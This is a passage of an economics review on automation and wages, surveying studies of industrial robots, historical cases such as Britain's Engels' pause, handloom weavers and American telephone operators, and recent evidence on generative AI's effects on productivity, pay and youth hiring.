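The American decompositions end in 2012, so they cannot explain why labour's share fell in 2025 and 2026. Gregory Daco's view that AI has concentrated income in fewer companies fits the superstar hypothesis, but rapid price increases could have raised profit margins at companies of every size. Newer firm accounts could help distinguish these explanations. The superstar explanation would gain support if labour's share held steady at the typical company while a few large ones, perhaps including AI developers, earned much more.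 A fall in labour's share at most companies would instead suggest higher markups or weaker bargaining power among workers.

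## Studies of firms and workers after robots and other automation arrived

Economists can test how automation affects pay more directly with data on industrial robots than with company accounts, because surveys and customs records show when industries and firms acquired robots. An industrial robot works without a human operator and can be reprogrammed for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. Some industries installed many robots and others almost none, so economists can compare places, companies and workers that were heavily exposed to robots with similar ones that were not.

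### Local areas and industries

*Robots and Jobs* (2020) compared 722 American commuting zones, areas in which most people live and work, between 1990 and 2007. Nobody counted robots by area, so Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. If carmakers employ 20% of a zone's workers and add ten robots per thousand workers, while other employers add none, the zone's exposure rises by two robots per thousand workers.

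American firms might install robots for reasons that also affect jobs directly, such as a dispute with a union. To exclude those reasons, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted American exposure from the spread of robots through the same industries in five European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them. This kind of predictor, called an instrument, can't remove shocks that hit an industry on both continents, so they controlled separately for Chinese imports and the decline of routine jobs. They also checked the years from 1970 to 1990 and found no unusual trends in the zones that later had the most exposure.

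One more robot per thousand workers, about the American increase from 1993 to 2007, reduced the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to a zone with no exposure. This amounts to about six fewer jobs per robot. Many of these jobs were in shops, construction and personal services, which lost customers when factory workers had less to spend. Wages fell most at the bottom and middle of the pay scale, and no education group gained, not even people with a master's degree or doctorate. In estimates that run to 2014, the effect on wages is about 40% larger and the effect on employment is about 40% smaller, perhaps because some jobs came back as pay fell.

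These figures come from comparing zones, so they leave out gains that reach the whole country. Robots in Detroit make cars cheaper in Florida too, and shareholders everywhere receive the profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model to add these gains and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered American wages by 0.42% and eliminated about 400,000 jobs. The model also shows capital income rising by 1.87%. Workers initially receive about two thirds of income in the model, so their loss is roughly as large as the gain to owners.

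The national estimates are weaker evidence than the local ones because they depend on the model's assumptions. One is that robots do their tasks about 30% more cheaply than people.

Across 19 American industries between 1992 and 2007, each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with a 0.8 percentage point fall in labour's share, although value added grew faster in the industries with more robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat this as a description rather than proof of cause and effect, but it matches the task model's prediction that automation lowers the labour share of the industry that adopts it.

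Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States but a different outcome. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the same method to 402 German areas from 1994 to 2014. Each robot removed about 1.7 manufacturing jobs and added about 2.0 jobs elsewhere, mostly in services that businesses buy, such as information technology, cleaning and security. Wages fell in manufacturing and rose in services, and the average wage barely changed.

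The German offset is less certain than it looks from those numbers. Areas with similar industries tend to have similar fortunes, so the 402 areas amount to fewer than 402 independent observations. After Dauth and colleagues allowed for this, neither the loss of manufacturing jobs nor the gain in service jobs was statistically significant at the usual threshold. The new service jobs also appeared mainly in areas exposed to robots in car production. Germany exports many cars, so its carmakers could expand more than firms that sell only at home, and the result may not carry over to other industries or countries.

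Germany's workforce adjusted to robots mainly through young people. Factories hired fewer of them, and they started their careers in services instead. In areas with more robots, they also became more likely to go to university and less likely to take an apprenticeship. An earlier version of the research called automation an important reason for the fall in labour's share of German income, according to Böckler Impuls (2017), a trade-union foundation's magazine.

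The most favourable results for workers come from comparing industries across countries. Graetz and Michaels estimated in *Robots at Work* that robots raised countries' annual growth by about 0.37 percentage points and increased wages. They found no significant effect on total hours worked, but some evidence that low- and middle-skilled people worked fewer hours. Some of the rise in average wages may therefore come from low-paid workers leaving rather than from raises. According to *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025), this research also found that labour's share of income fell in industries that used more robots.

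### Firms that bought robots

Studies of individual firms seem to contradict the American area results, because firms that buy robots usually hire more people.

Koch, Manuylov and Smolka compared Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots with similar ones that did not. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, identified 598 French manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015, out of about 55,000. These were only 1% of firms but employed 20% of French manufacturing workers. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen linked Dutch import records to tax records for 2009 to 2020. The table shows how adopters changed relative to other firms:

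| Country | Output | Employment | Labour share, percentage points | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | +20% to +25% | +10% | −5 to −7 | No change |
| France | +20% | +11% | −4.3 | +0.9% |
| Netherlands | +15% | +4% | −5 | Differs by type of job |

The Spanish figure for the labour share is labour costs as a share of output, and the French figure for output is value added.

The three studies agree closely on the labour share. In Spain, output per worker rose by roughly 9% to 14% while average pay did not change. Firms that automated did pay more in total wages, because they employed more people.

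*Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum, 2021) found a similar pattern in Denmark and also broke down wages by type of worker. Output at firms that adopted robots grew by 20% and their total wage bill by 8%, so the wage bill fell by about a tenth relative to output. Spending on production workers, such as welders and assemblers, fell by 20%, while the firms hired more technicians, engineers and researchers.

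These firms chose to buy robots. Large, productive firms are more likely to do so, and a firm may buy robots because it expects to grow. Humlum matched each adopter with a firm of similar size in the same industry, and the pairs also had similar employment and pay before the purchase. Matching cannot account for plans that only the firm's managers knew about.

A technology subsidy in Finland comes closer to an experiment. Johannes Hirvonen, Aapo Stenhammar and Joonas Tuhkuri, in *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (2022), compared manufacturers that received the subsidy with applicants that did not. Firms that used it to buy advanced equipment hired more workers, and the mix of skills stayed about the same. They mostly used the equipment to make new products rather than to make existing ones with fewer people.

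The Finnish result is weak evidence about robots because the subsidy covered many kinds of machinery, but it does show that adding machines is not the same as automating work. Acemoglu and Restrepo found the same distinction across American commuting zones, where exposure to capital equipment other than robots was associated with slightly higher employment and wages.

### Why adopters grow while their competitors shrink

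Suppose an industry has ten firms, each employing ten workers and selling 100 units. Two firms install robots and cut their prices, and each now sells 150 units and employs 11 people. The lower prices raise the industry's total sales only from 1,000 units to 1,020. The other eight firms' combined sales therefore fall from 800 units to 720, and they need 72 workers instead of 80.

Suppose an industry employs 100 people, 20 at firms that adopt robots and 80 at firms that don't. If employment then rises by 10% at the adopters and falls by 10% at the others, the industry employs 94 people. A researcher who compares the two groups of firms would measure both changes correctly but might conclude that robots create jobs, because the firms used for comparison were themselves harmed by robots.

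French data fit this account. When firms with robots gained 10 percentage points of a manufacturer's market, that manufacturer's employment fell by 2.5%. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo calculated that the spread of robots to a fifth of French manufacturing lowered employment by 3.2% overall, with growth at the adopters adding 0.7% and losses at competitors subtracting 3.9%. In Spain, firms without robots lost 10% of their jobs when robot users' share of industry sales rose from zero to one half, according to *Robots and firms*, the researchers' own summary on VoxEU.

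These calculations leave out effects on other industries. If cheaper goods leave customers with more to spend elsewhere, or if growing firms buy more services, other industries may hire the people that competitors dismissed. The German results suggest that this happened in Germany, while the American results suggest that local services lost jobs too. The studies of firms and areas are therefore compatible, but they don't show what happened to total employment in France or Spain.

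The French data also bear on the superstar explanation for the falling labour share. Labour's share of French manufacturing income fell by 0.9 percentage points between 2010 and 2015, although it rose at the average firm, as in the United States. Robot adopters account for about 80% of the part of the decline that Autor and colleagues' method attributes to reallocation. These firms were already large before they bought robots, but their labour shares were not unusually low. Their labour shares fell as they expanded, much like those of the American plants that Kehrig and Vincent studied.

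### What happened to individual workers

Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen followed 333,000 Dutch workers over time, which let them distinguish raises from changes in who was employed. At firms that adopted robots, hourly wages were 5.4% lower for workers whose tasks robots can take over, such as manual workers in routine jobs, and 3.4% higher for other workers. When they compared each worker only with the same worker in other years, the effects shrank to a loss of 1% and a gain of 1.5%. Much of the original gap existed because adopters already employed people with greater earning potential in the jobs that robots could not do. Some firm studies without this correction may therefore have mistaken differences between workers for effects of robots.

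Robots at competing firms also lowered pay for Dutch workers in replaceable jobs and raised it for other workers, probably because demand for their skills grew across the industry. In Mileni Munari's model of these losses, an automating firm takes a rival's customers, and the rival's workers can lose pay because they cannot move freely to a better employer.

In Germany, robots made people more likely to stay with their employer. Dauth and colleagues followed about 720,000 manufacturing workers from 1994 to 2014 and compared industries at the 75th and 25th percentiles of robot growth. In the industries with more robots:

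- Workers spent 171 more days with their original employer, about two thirds of them in a different occupation.
- They earned more from that employer over the twenty years, by 43% of one year's pay.
- They earned less from all other employers, by 52% of one year's pay.

The net loss is about 9% of one year's pay over two decades, too small to distinguish from zero. Dauth and colleagues conclude that workers who stayed with their original employer benefited and those who had to leave lost. The 171 extra days of employment at the original employer equal 47% of a year, which alone could explain the extra earnings there. Workers who stayed seem to have benefited mainly from job security rather than faster raises.

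Occupation mattered more than education. Machine operators lost about 41% of a year's pay over the period, while managers, engineers and scientists had small gains that could be due to chance. In areas with strong unions, workers were about twice as likely to stay with their employer because of robots, though such areas may differ in other ways.

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, a Dutch study by James Bessen, Maarten Goos, Anna Salomons and Wiljan van den Berge, covered a wider range of automation and found larger losses. It compared workers at firms whose spending on automation suddenly jumped with workers at firms that automated later. Over the five years after the jump, people who already worked at an automating firm lost about a tenth of one year's earnings on average. Most of the loss came from days without work after they left the firm, not from lower hourly wages,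 and benefits replaced only part of it. Because the average includes many people who stayed and lost little, those who left because of automation must have lost much more.

Age may explain part of the difference between the German and Dutch results. Bessen and colleagues found that older workers bore most of the losses. Dauth and colleagues followed only people aged 22 to 44 in 1994, which leaves out older workers, who had the fewest years left to learn another job.

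In Humlum's model of the Danish economy, too, older production workers lose the most. He estimates that robots raised average real wages by 0.8%, but lowered those of production workers by 5.4% and raised those of technical workers by 3.3%. Production workers' losses would have been eight times larger if people could not have changed occupations. Younger workers can benefit from robots even if they start on the production line, because they have time to move into better-paid technical work.

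Humlum estimates that robots raised average wages in Denmark, while Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that they lowered them in the United States. Both studies use models to extend results from firms or areas to the whole economy, and the models use different values for how easily workers change jobs and how much robots cut costs. The evidence that robots hurt production workers is much stronger than the evidence on whether they raised or lowered average pay.

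### How much extra profit workers receive

Firms that adopt robots become more productive, and some earn more than the normal return on capital. Workers might receive part of that extra profit, an arrangement economists call rent sharing. Firms may share it to keep experienced staff or because workers can bargain for it.

The best evidence on rent sharing comes from patents. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova, Williams and Zidar, 2019) compared American firms whose patent applications the patent office initially allowed with firms whose applications it initially rejected. A valuable patent raises a firm's income without necessarily replacing workers, so the comparison isolates what firms do with extra money.

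On average, workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar. Those who had been at the firm since the year of the application received about twice that share, but starting pay for new hires did not rise. Most of the gains went to men and to people in the top half of the firm's pay scale. Kline and colleagues infer that firms shared the money with senior workers because they were the most expensive to replace.

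Productivity gains from robots seem to reach workers less than gains from patents do. At French firms that adopted robots, output per hour rose by 9.5% and hourly pay by 0.9%, a pass-through of about 0.1 in growth rates. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo contrast this with a pass-through of about 0.35 from patents. They expected a lower figure for robots because a machine that replaces workers raises output per hour more than it raises the value of the remaining workers.

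Even 0.1 may be too high. Production workers became a smaller share of the workforce at French adopters. If they earned less than their colleagues, that shift would raise average pay even if nobody got a raise. The small wage gain also disappeared when the researchers gave large firms more weight.

A pass-through of 0.1 is in line with other research, however. David Card, Ana Rute Cardoso, Jörg Heining and Patrick Kline reviewed estimates from several countries in *Firms and Labor Market Inequality* (2018) and found that most lay between 0.05 and 0.15. At those rates, a firm with 10% higher productivity would pay its workers 0.5% to 1.5% more. Many of those studies used ordinary changes in firms' productivity, which can be temporary or badly measured, and both problems lower the estimate. The French adopters therefore shared little of the gain, but not necessarily less than other firms whose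 productivity rose.

Automation can also take away extra pay that workers already had. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024) that firms have the strongest reason to automate jobs that pay above the market rate, because replacing those workers saves the most money.

Suppose a welder earns $30 an hour but could earn only $24 elsewhere, and a robot can do an hour of the same work for $27. The employer saves $3 an hour by buying the robot, and the welder moves to the other job and loses $6 an hour. If the $24 wage reflects the value of what the welder produces there, the economy as a whole is $3 an hour worse off, because the robot costs $27 and the welder's new work is worth only $24. The employer would not have bought the robot if the welder's original wage had been $24.

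Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the loss of above-market pay accounts for about a fifth of automation's contribution to pay inequality between groups of American workers since 1980. They also calculate that replacing workers paid above the market rate cancelled 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation over the period.

The size of these effects is uncertain because nobody can directly observe what a worker would have earned elsewhere. Some of the apparent extra pay may be for skills missing from the data. If so, displaced workers could take those skills to another employer, and both their losses and the waste would be smaller. But the Dutch finding that displaced workers lost earnings mainly because they spent time out of work suggests that many could not quickly find an equally good job.

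## Historical cases from the Industrial Revolution to the telephone exchange

Studies of robots follow people for about twenty years at most, which may be too short for wages to adjust to a major technology. Historical records cover much longer periods. In Britain, where factory machinery first spread, average pay lagged behind productivity for about two generations and then closed most of the gap.

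### Engels' pause

In 1845, Friedrich Engels described English manufacturers growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, uses the name for the decades when British output per worker grew but real wages barely did. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. The pause was deepest from 1800 to 1830:

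| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wages, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about 50% in the mid-nineteenth, then returned to 60% around 1900. Capital's share more than doubled, from 20% to over 40%, with part of the gain coming from landowners' share.

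Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. New technology made workers more productive, but each job in a growing town also required equipment, housing and roads, and employers could hardly use labour in their place. He estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was only about 0.2. In the standard model, more productive workers earn more unless this elasticity is smaller than capital's share of income. Britain met this unusual condition, so the gains went to the owners of capital.

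The higher profits eventually ended the shortage. Workers saved almost nothing, while capitalists saved about 20% of their profits. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. Once capital was growing as fast as the economy needed, wages rose along with productivity.

Allen fitted his model to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and it correctly reproduced when wages began to rise between those dates. In a simulation without population growth, the pause in wage growth almost disappears, because there are fewer new workers to equip. But population growth alone does not cause a pause, since it was just as fast after 1860, when wages kept up. The model has no separate term for machines taking over tasks, so it cannot show how much displacement contributed.

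### Disputed wages and prices

Allen's wage figures come from the historian Charles Feinstein. The economic historian Gregory Clark used a different consumer price index and found faster growth. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report that real wages rose by 21% from 1770 to 1833 in Feinstein's series and by 40% in Clark's.

When Allen refitted his model to Clark's wage estimates, the pause became milder but did not disappear. Clark's conclusion that workers gained more than capitalists also depends on his estimate that output per person grew by only 29% between 1760 and 1860, instead of the usual 73%. Allen objects that Clark overestimated income in 1801, and therefore underestimated later growth, because he used rents from new leases, which rose faster than average rents during the inflation of the Napoleonic Wars.

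Crafts (2022) poses a more serious challenge in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*. He agrees that output per worker grew faster than pay adjusted for consumer prices, but finds that pay adjusted for the prices of what workers produced roughly kept up with productivity, so labour's share of income changed little. The pay identity then implies that the gap came mainly from consumer prices rising faster than output prices.

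Allen's own figures suggest that prices played some part. If the same price index applied to pay and output, pay growth of 12% and output growth of 46% would mean that labour's share fell by about 23%. Measured at the prices of the time, he puts the fall at 10%, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, though this covers a shorter period. If Crafts is right, a shortage of capital explains less of the pause, and bad harvests, war and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846, explain more. Either way, workers could buy little more in the 1820s than in 1800.

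### Handloom and power-loom weavers

The cotton industry mechanised spinning before weaving, and the two changes affected workers very differently. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had reduced this to 300 hours. Weavers still worked by hand, usually at home, and the abundant cheap yarn raised demand for them. Many former spinners took up weaving, which was easy to learn. In the best years, weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

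Handloom weavers' pay then collapsed. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, they earned 240 pence (20 shillings) a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Adjusted for consumer prices, their pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Hourly pay probably fell even further, because weavers worked longer to make up for lower rates. Some of the evidence comes from weavers who were petitioning Parliament for help and may have exaggerated, but piece-rate records and unsympathetic witnesses support their account.

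The power loom can explain only part of the collapse. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, compared with 240,000 handloom weavers, and the earliest ones were hardly faster than handlooms. The number of handloom weavers had grown by about 30% since 1806, so competition among them probably caused much of the early damage. Power looms became a greater threat in the 1820s, when they were up to 7.5 times as fast, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000.

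Few weavers could move to better jobs. Weaving factories employed only 11,000 people in 1820, and their owners preferred women and children, whom they could pay less. Many weavers also disliked factory discipline. More than 200,000 people were still weaving by hand in the early 1830s. Other industries offered little relief. Coal miners earned about the same in 1822 as in 1800, before adjusting for prices. Even in the cotton factories, real pay hardly rose between 1820 and 1850.

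These events probably influenced David Ricardo. He told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce demand for labour, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* that withdrew this view.

Later factory weavers did better as they became more skilled. *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) finds that labour-saving technical change accounts for almost all of the rapid growth in output per worker in nineteenth-century cotton weaving, but that much of the saving came from weavers' new knowledge and skills rather than from inventions. In *Learning by Doing* (2015), Bessen argues that American weavers' pay rose substantially only decades after the power loom arrived, when mills had begun to compete for experienced workers. The handloom weavers did not share in this gain, which went mostly to a later generation.

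### American farms

In the United States, machines displaced large numbers of farm workers from the second half of the nineteenth century onward. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that new jobs in factories and offices created demand for labour during the same decades.

A simplified example shows how industry could make up for the loss. Suppose farms earn a third of all income and industry earns the rest, and that labour's share falls from 33% to 17% on farms but rises from 47% to 55% in industry. Workers receive about 42% of total income before and after, because the gain in industry is half the size of the loss on farms but applies to twice as much income. If farms' share of total income then shrinks to a fifth, workers receive about 47%.

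Factories and railways needed machinists, repairmen, conductors and managers, and offices needed clerks. Tractors and combine harvesters continued the mechanisation of farming in the twentieth century, when many workers again found factory and clerical jobs.

The growth of factory and office work does not show whether the farmhands who lost work got the new jobs or whether their children did.

### Telephone operators

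The automation of American telephone exchanges provides much better evidence on individuals, because it eliminated the same job in different cities at different times. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into switchboards. In 1920 they made up about 2% of employed American women, and about 4% of those who were young, white and born in the United States. Most worked for AT&T, which over the next two decades equipped about half of its network to let customers dial local calls themselves.

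*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses company archives and newspapers to date each city's switch to dialling. It compares 261 cities that switched by 1940 with about 2,600 that did not, all with populations of up to 100,000. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so the comparison adjusts for population. Among cities of similar size, the timing was partly arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did so in 1939. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% after a switch.

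To find out what happened to existing operators, Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 of them from one census to the next. They used online family trees to follow women who changed their names when they married. They then compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere, and with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods. Up to ten years after a switch, operators in the affected cities were:

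- 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone company operators, a fall of about a third.
- 4 points less likely to have any job, or 7 points if they had been over 25.
- 10 points more likely, if they still worked, to be in a lower-paying occupation than before.

The operators who still worked were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than those of operators in other cities. This estimate probably misses some losses, because it uses the typical pay of each occupation rather than each woman's earnings.

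Young women who entered the job market later fared better. After a switch, operators' share of young women's jobs fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share of typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and that of waitresses by 0.8. The share of young women in work did not change noticeably. The new mix of occupations paid about 1% less overall, and about 2% less for those aged 16 to 20.

The employment finding is less certain than it sounds. The lost operator jobs were equivalent to 0.66% of the young women in these cities, but the estimated change in employment has a margin of error of more than 0.8 percentage points, so the data cannot rule out, at the usual statistical threshold, that none of the jobs were replaced. Growth in other occupations' shares does not settle whether they were, because the shares must add up to 100%.

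Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for young women's work. Much of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries in those cities before. The dial system did little to raise productivity, so cheaper telephone service probably does not explain the growth. Replacement jobs were scarcer in cities that depended on manufacturing and during the Great Depression, which suggests that new tasks do not appear automatically when workers become available.

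### Why wages caught up

The adjustments took very different lengths of time:

| Group | What happened | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| British hand spinners | Many moved into better-paid weaving | A few years, but the high pay ended around 1800 |
| Handloom weavers | Pay collapsed | No recovery in their trade |
| British workers on average | Real wages began to rise steadily | Nearly 40 years after productivity growth accelerated |
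| American farm workers | Machines displaced many while factory and office jobs grew | Several decades |
| Existing telephone operators | Many left work or moved to lower-paying jobs | Still worse off up to ten years later |
| Young women entering work later | Other jobs seem to have replaced operating | Within about ten years |

Acemoglu and Johnson attribute Britain's later wage growth to new tasks and to workers' growing power. Railways and heavy industry created jobs in design, repair and office work, mostly after 1850. Allen's explanation, the growth of capital, fits the same dates. British wage data cannot separate the effects of capital and new tasks because the two grew together. A new railway, for example, added to the country's capital and also employed engineers and clerks. The telephone study is more direct evidence that new tasks matter because it compares cities in the same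 years.

Schooling probably did not start the rise in British wages. Literacy and school attendance had increased little when wages began to rise. If employers had been short of educated staff, skilled workers' pay should have grown faster than other workers' pay, but it did not. Schooling may have mattered more for American women in the 1920s and 1930s, when high school graduates could move into office work. But schooling was rising in cities with and without dial telephones, so the study cannot measure its contribution.

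Unions and the vote also came too late to start the rise in wages. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and most gained the vote only in 1884. Unions did not have secure legal status until 1871, yet wages had been growing steadily since the late 1830s. Greater power, cheap American grain, and emigration, which made workers scarcer, may still have helped workers after 1860, when wages grew faster than productivity. Allen's model tracks wages fairly well without any of these factors, but it fits the division of income less closely after 1860.

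Workers had little political power in either round of cotton mechanisation, but displaced spinners, unlike displaced weavers, could move into a growing trade. Differences in power therefore cannot explain why spinners did better. Demand for work that machines could not yet do is a more convincing explanation. That demand did not protect workers for long, however, and stronger unions might have slowed the fall in weavers' pay.

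### What a handful of cases cannot establish

These cases cannot show how long workers usually wait for gains from automation. Historians tend to study technologies that caused obvious disruption, so less dramatic changes are missing. Britain industrialised only once, during a long war and a population boom, and nobody can observe how wages would have developed without the machines. There are also too few cases to tell whether cities that automated their telephone exchanges adjusted faster than Britain because fewer jobs were at stake, because the economy was richer or because other employers happened to need typists.

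The telephone study establishes cause and effect most convincingly, but it covers a machine that did one narrow job. Displaced operators could apply for office work, such as typing, that the dial system could not do. Handloom weaving is the closest to a case in which machines also take over neighbouring work, since spinning was already mechanised when weavers needed other jobs. Even then, most other work in Britain still required people, so none of these cases can show what happens to pay when machines can do most jobs.

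## Experiments and payroll data on generative AI

Generative AI can take over parts of the office work that displaced telephone operators once moved into. When it helps a worker finish a task faster, the employer may get more finished output, and only then might pay rise. Researchers have measured task speed, output and pay separately, often for different tools and years.

### Early experiments

In a 2023 study, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang assigned writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals and gave some of them ChatGPT. Access cut the time per task by 40% and raised the assessed quality by 18%, according to Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. At that speed, a person can do about 67% more per hour. The weaker writers gained the most from having access.

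Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at one company and found that those with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The less experienced agents improved most, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and sometimes gave slightly worse answers.

Beginners do not always gain the most from AI. Simone Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024, and that experienced programmers accounted for the whole gain. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that beginners used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for experienced programmers. Experience may matter more in programming than in customer support because a support agent can often pass on a suggested answer unchanged, while a programmer has to judge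 whether the code works.

These results don't show whether workers earned more. The writing experiment had no employer who could raise pay. The support company could have paid its agents more, taken on more customers, or handled the same number of problems with 13% fewer agents. Pay also depends on what agents could earn elsewhere, which one company's software hardly changes. And if an AI assistant lets beginners do nearly as well as experts, employers may be less willing to pay extra for expertise.

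### From code to finished software

Programmers leave detailed records of their work, so researchers can trace a productivity gain from the first lines of code to the finished product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output within a year. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for checking before it becomes part of a program.

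The company nearly reached its target after ten months. A developer's pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, to about 1.5 times the earlier level after adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. At most a fifth of the increase came from people working more days, which is not higher output per hour. The pull requests also became larger, and developers did not undo a larger share of them.

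Code review was harder to speed up. Reviewers each handled about twice as many pull requests and increasingly approved them without comment, and software took over much of the reviewing. The company gave staff unlimited access to AI tools, so He and colleagues consider its gains an upper bound rather than an industry average. Developers also knew management was counting pull requests, which gave them a reason to submit more even if customers didn't benefit.

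*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the gain further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The table shows the paper's estimates for adopters of each of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete assigned tasks on their own.

| Measure | Level after adopting all three, relative to no AI |
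|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions of a program) | 1.3 times |

New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

They attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. A simplified example shows what such a low number means. Let X be the amount of code, H the hours of human checking and Y the finished software, all equal to 1 at the start, with code and checking equally important:

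Y = (½ × X^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If the amount of code grows 2.8-fold and checking stays the same, finished software grows by about 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Checking has become a bottleneck, because output cannot keep growing without more of it. An extra hour of checking now adds about 2.4 times as much finished software as before, so companies might bid up reviewers' pay, unless the people who used to write code become reviewers too. Neither study of programmers measured pay.

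Counting releases may understate the gain, because one release can contain more features than another. The estimates could also be too high, because Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similar developer a year earlier, and other things changed between the two years. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI. Their data lack much of the software that companies write for their own use.

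### Pay in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) examined pay directly in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as software development, customer support, accounting and teaching. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

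Where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied their own chatbot and trained people to use it, 93% of these workers had tried a chatbot at work, 28% used one daily and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day.

Chatbot users earned 4% to 9% more than similar non-users in the same occupations, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT's release, and the gap did not widen afterward. Humlum and Vestergaard rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. The 2025 version of the study set the limit at 1%, according to FlowingData (2025), so the newer estimates are less precise.

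A 2% limit on the earnings effect doesn't show that pass-through was low. If chatbots raised the average user's productivity by 3%, workers could have received two thirds of the gain without the study detecting it. The heaviest users are more informative. Someone who saves an hour in an eight-hour day can do about 14% more per hour, yet people who reported saving that much had no unusual growth in earnings. But they may have overestimated the time they saved, as people in some other studies did.

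Workers' own estimates also suggest low pass-through. Nearly 98% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. On average, users reported an effect of between 0% and 0.5%, depending on their occupation and employer. That is about a tenth of the time savings they reported. If the saved time became extra output, pass-through was roughly 0.1, about the same as at French manufacturers that bought robots.

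Slow pay negotiations are not an obvious explanation, because most of these workers negotiate with their employer every year. Software developers and marketing staff, whose pay is relatively flexible, did no better than teachers, whose pay is set centrally, although the estimates for single occupations are imprecise. Among users, 85% spent at least some of the time they saved on other work tasks. Their employers may have gained output that was hard to attribute to individual workers, and some workers may have accepted easier work instead of a raise.

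Chatbots also created new tasks, which in the task model should raise demand for labour. About 8% of users had taken on new tasks where their employer did not promote chatbots, and about 17% had where it did. But some of this work only deals with problems that AI caused. Many teachers, for example, now check for homework that pupils wrote with a chatbot. Unlike the new tasks in the model, this checking can take up teachers' time without making the school more productive.

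Some users may have gained by changing occupation. Chatbot users moved into new occupations more often than non-users after ChatGPT's release, and those who moved saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points more than other employed Danes did. That comparison overstates the benefit of AI, because people often change jobs for better pay anyway. Only about 3 of the 12 points came from moving to occupations that generally pay more.

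Company surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia are consistent with the Danish results. Most firms had adopted generative AI but saw little effect on employment or productivity, according to research by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues that Humlum and Vestergaard cite.

### Young workers in the United States

Pay records cover only people with jobs, so they omit anyone a company decided not to hire. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for signs of these missing hires in the payroll company ADP's monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much language models could help with their tasks.

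Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%.

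Companies mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Base pay hardly differed between occupations exposed to AI and other occupations, although the records leave out bonuses and company shares. If AI caused the drop in hiring, a study of pay alone would have missed most of the harm.

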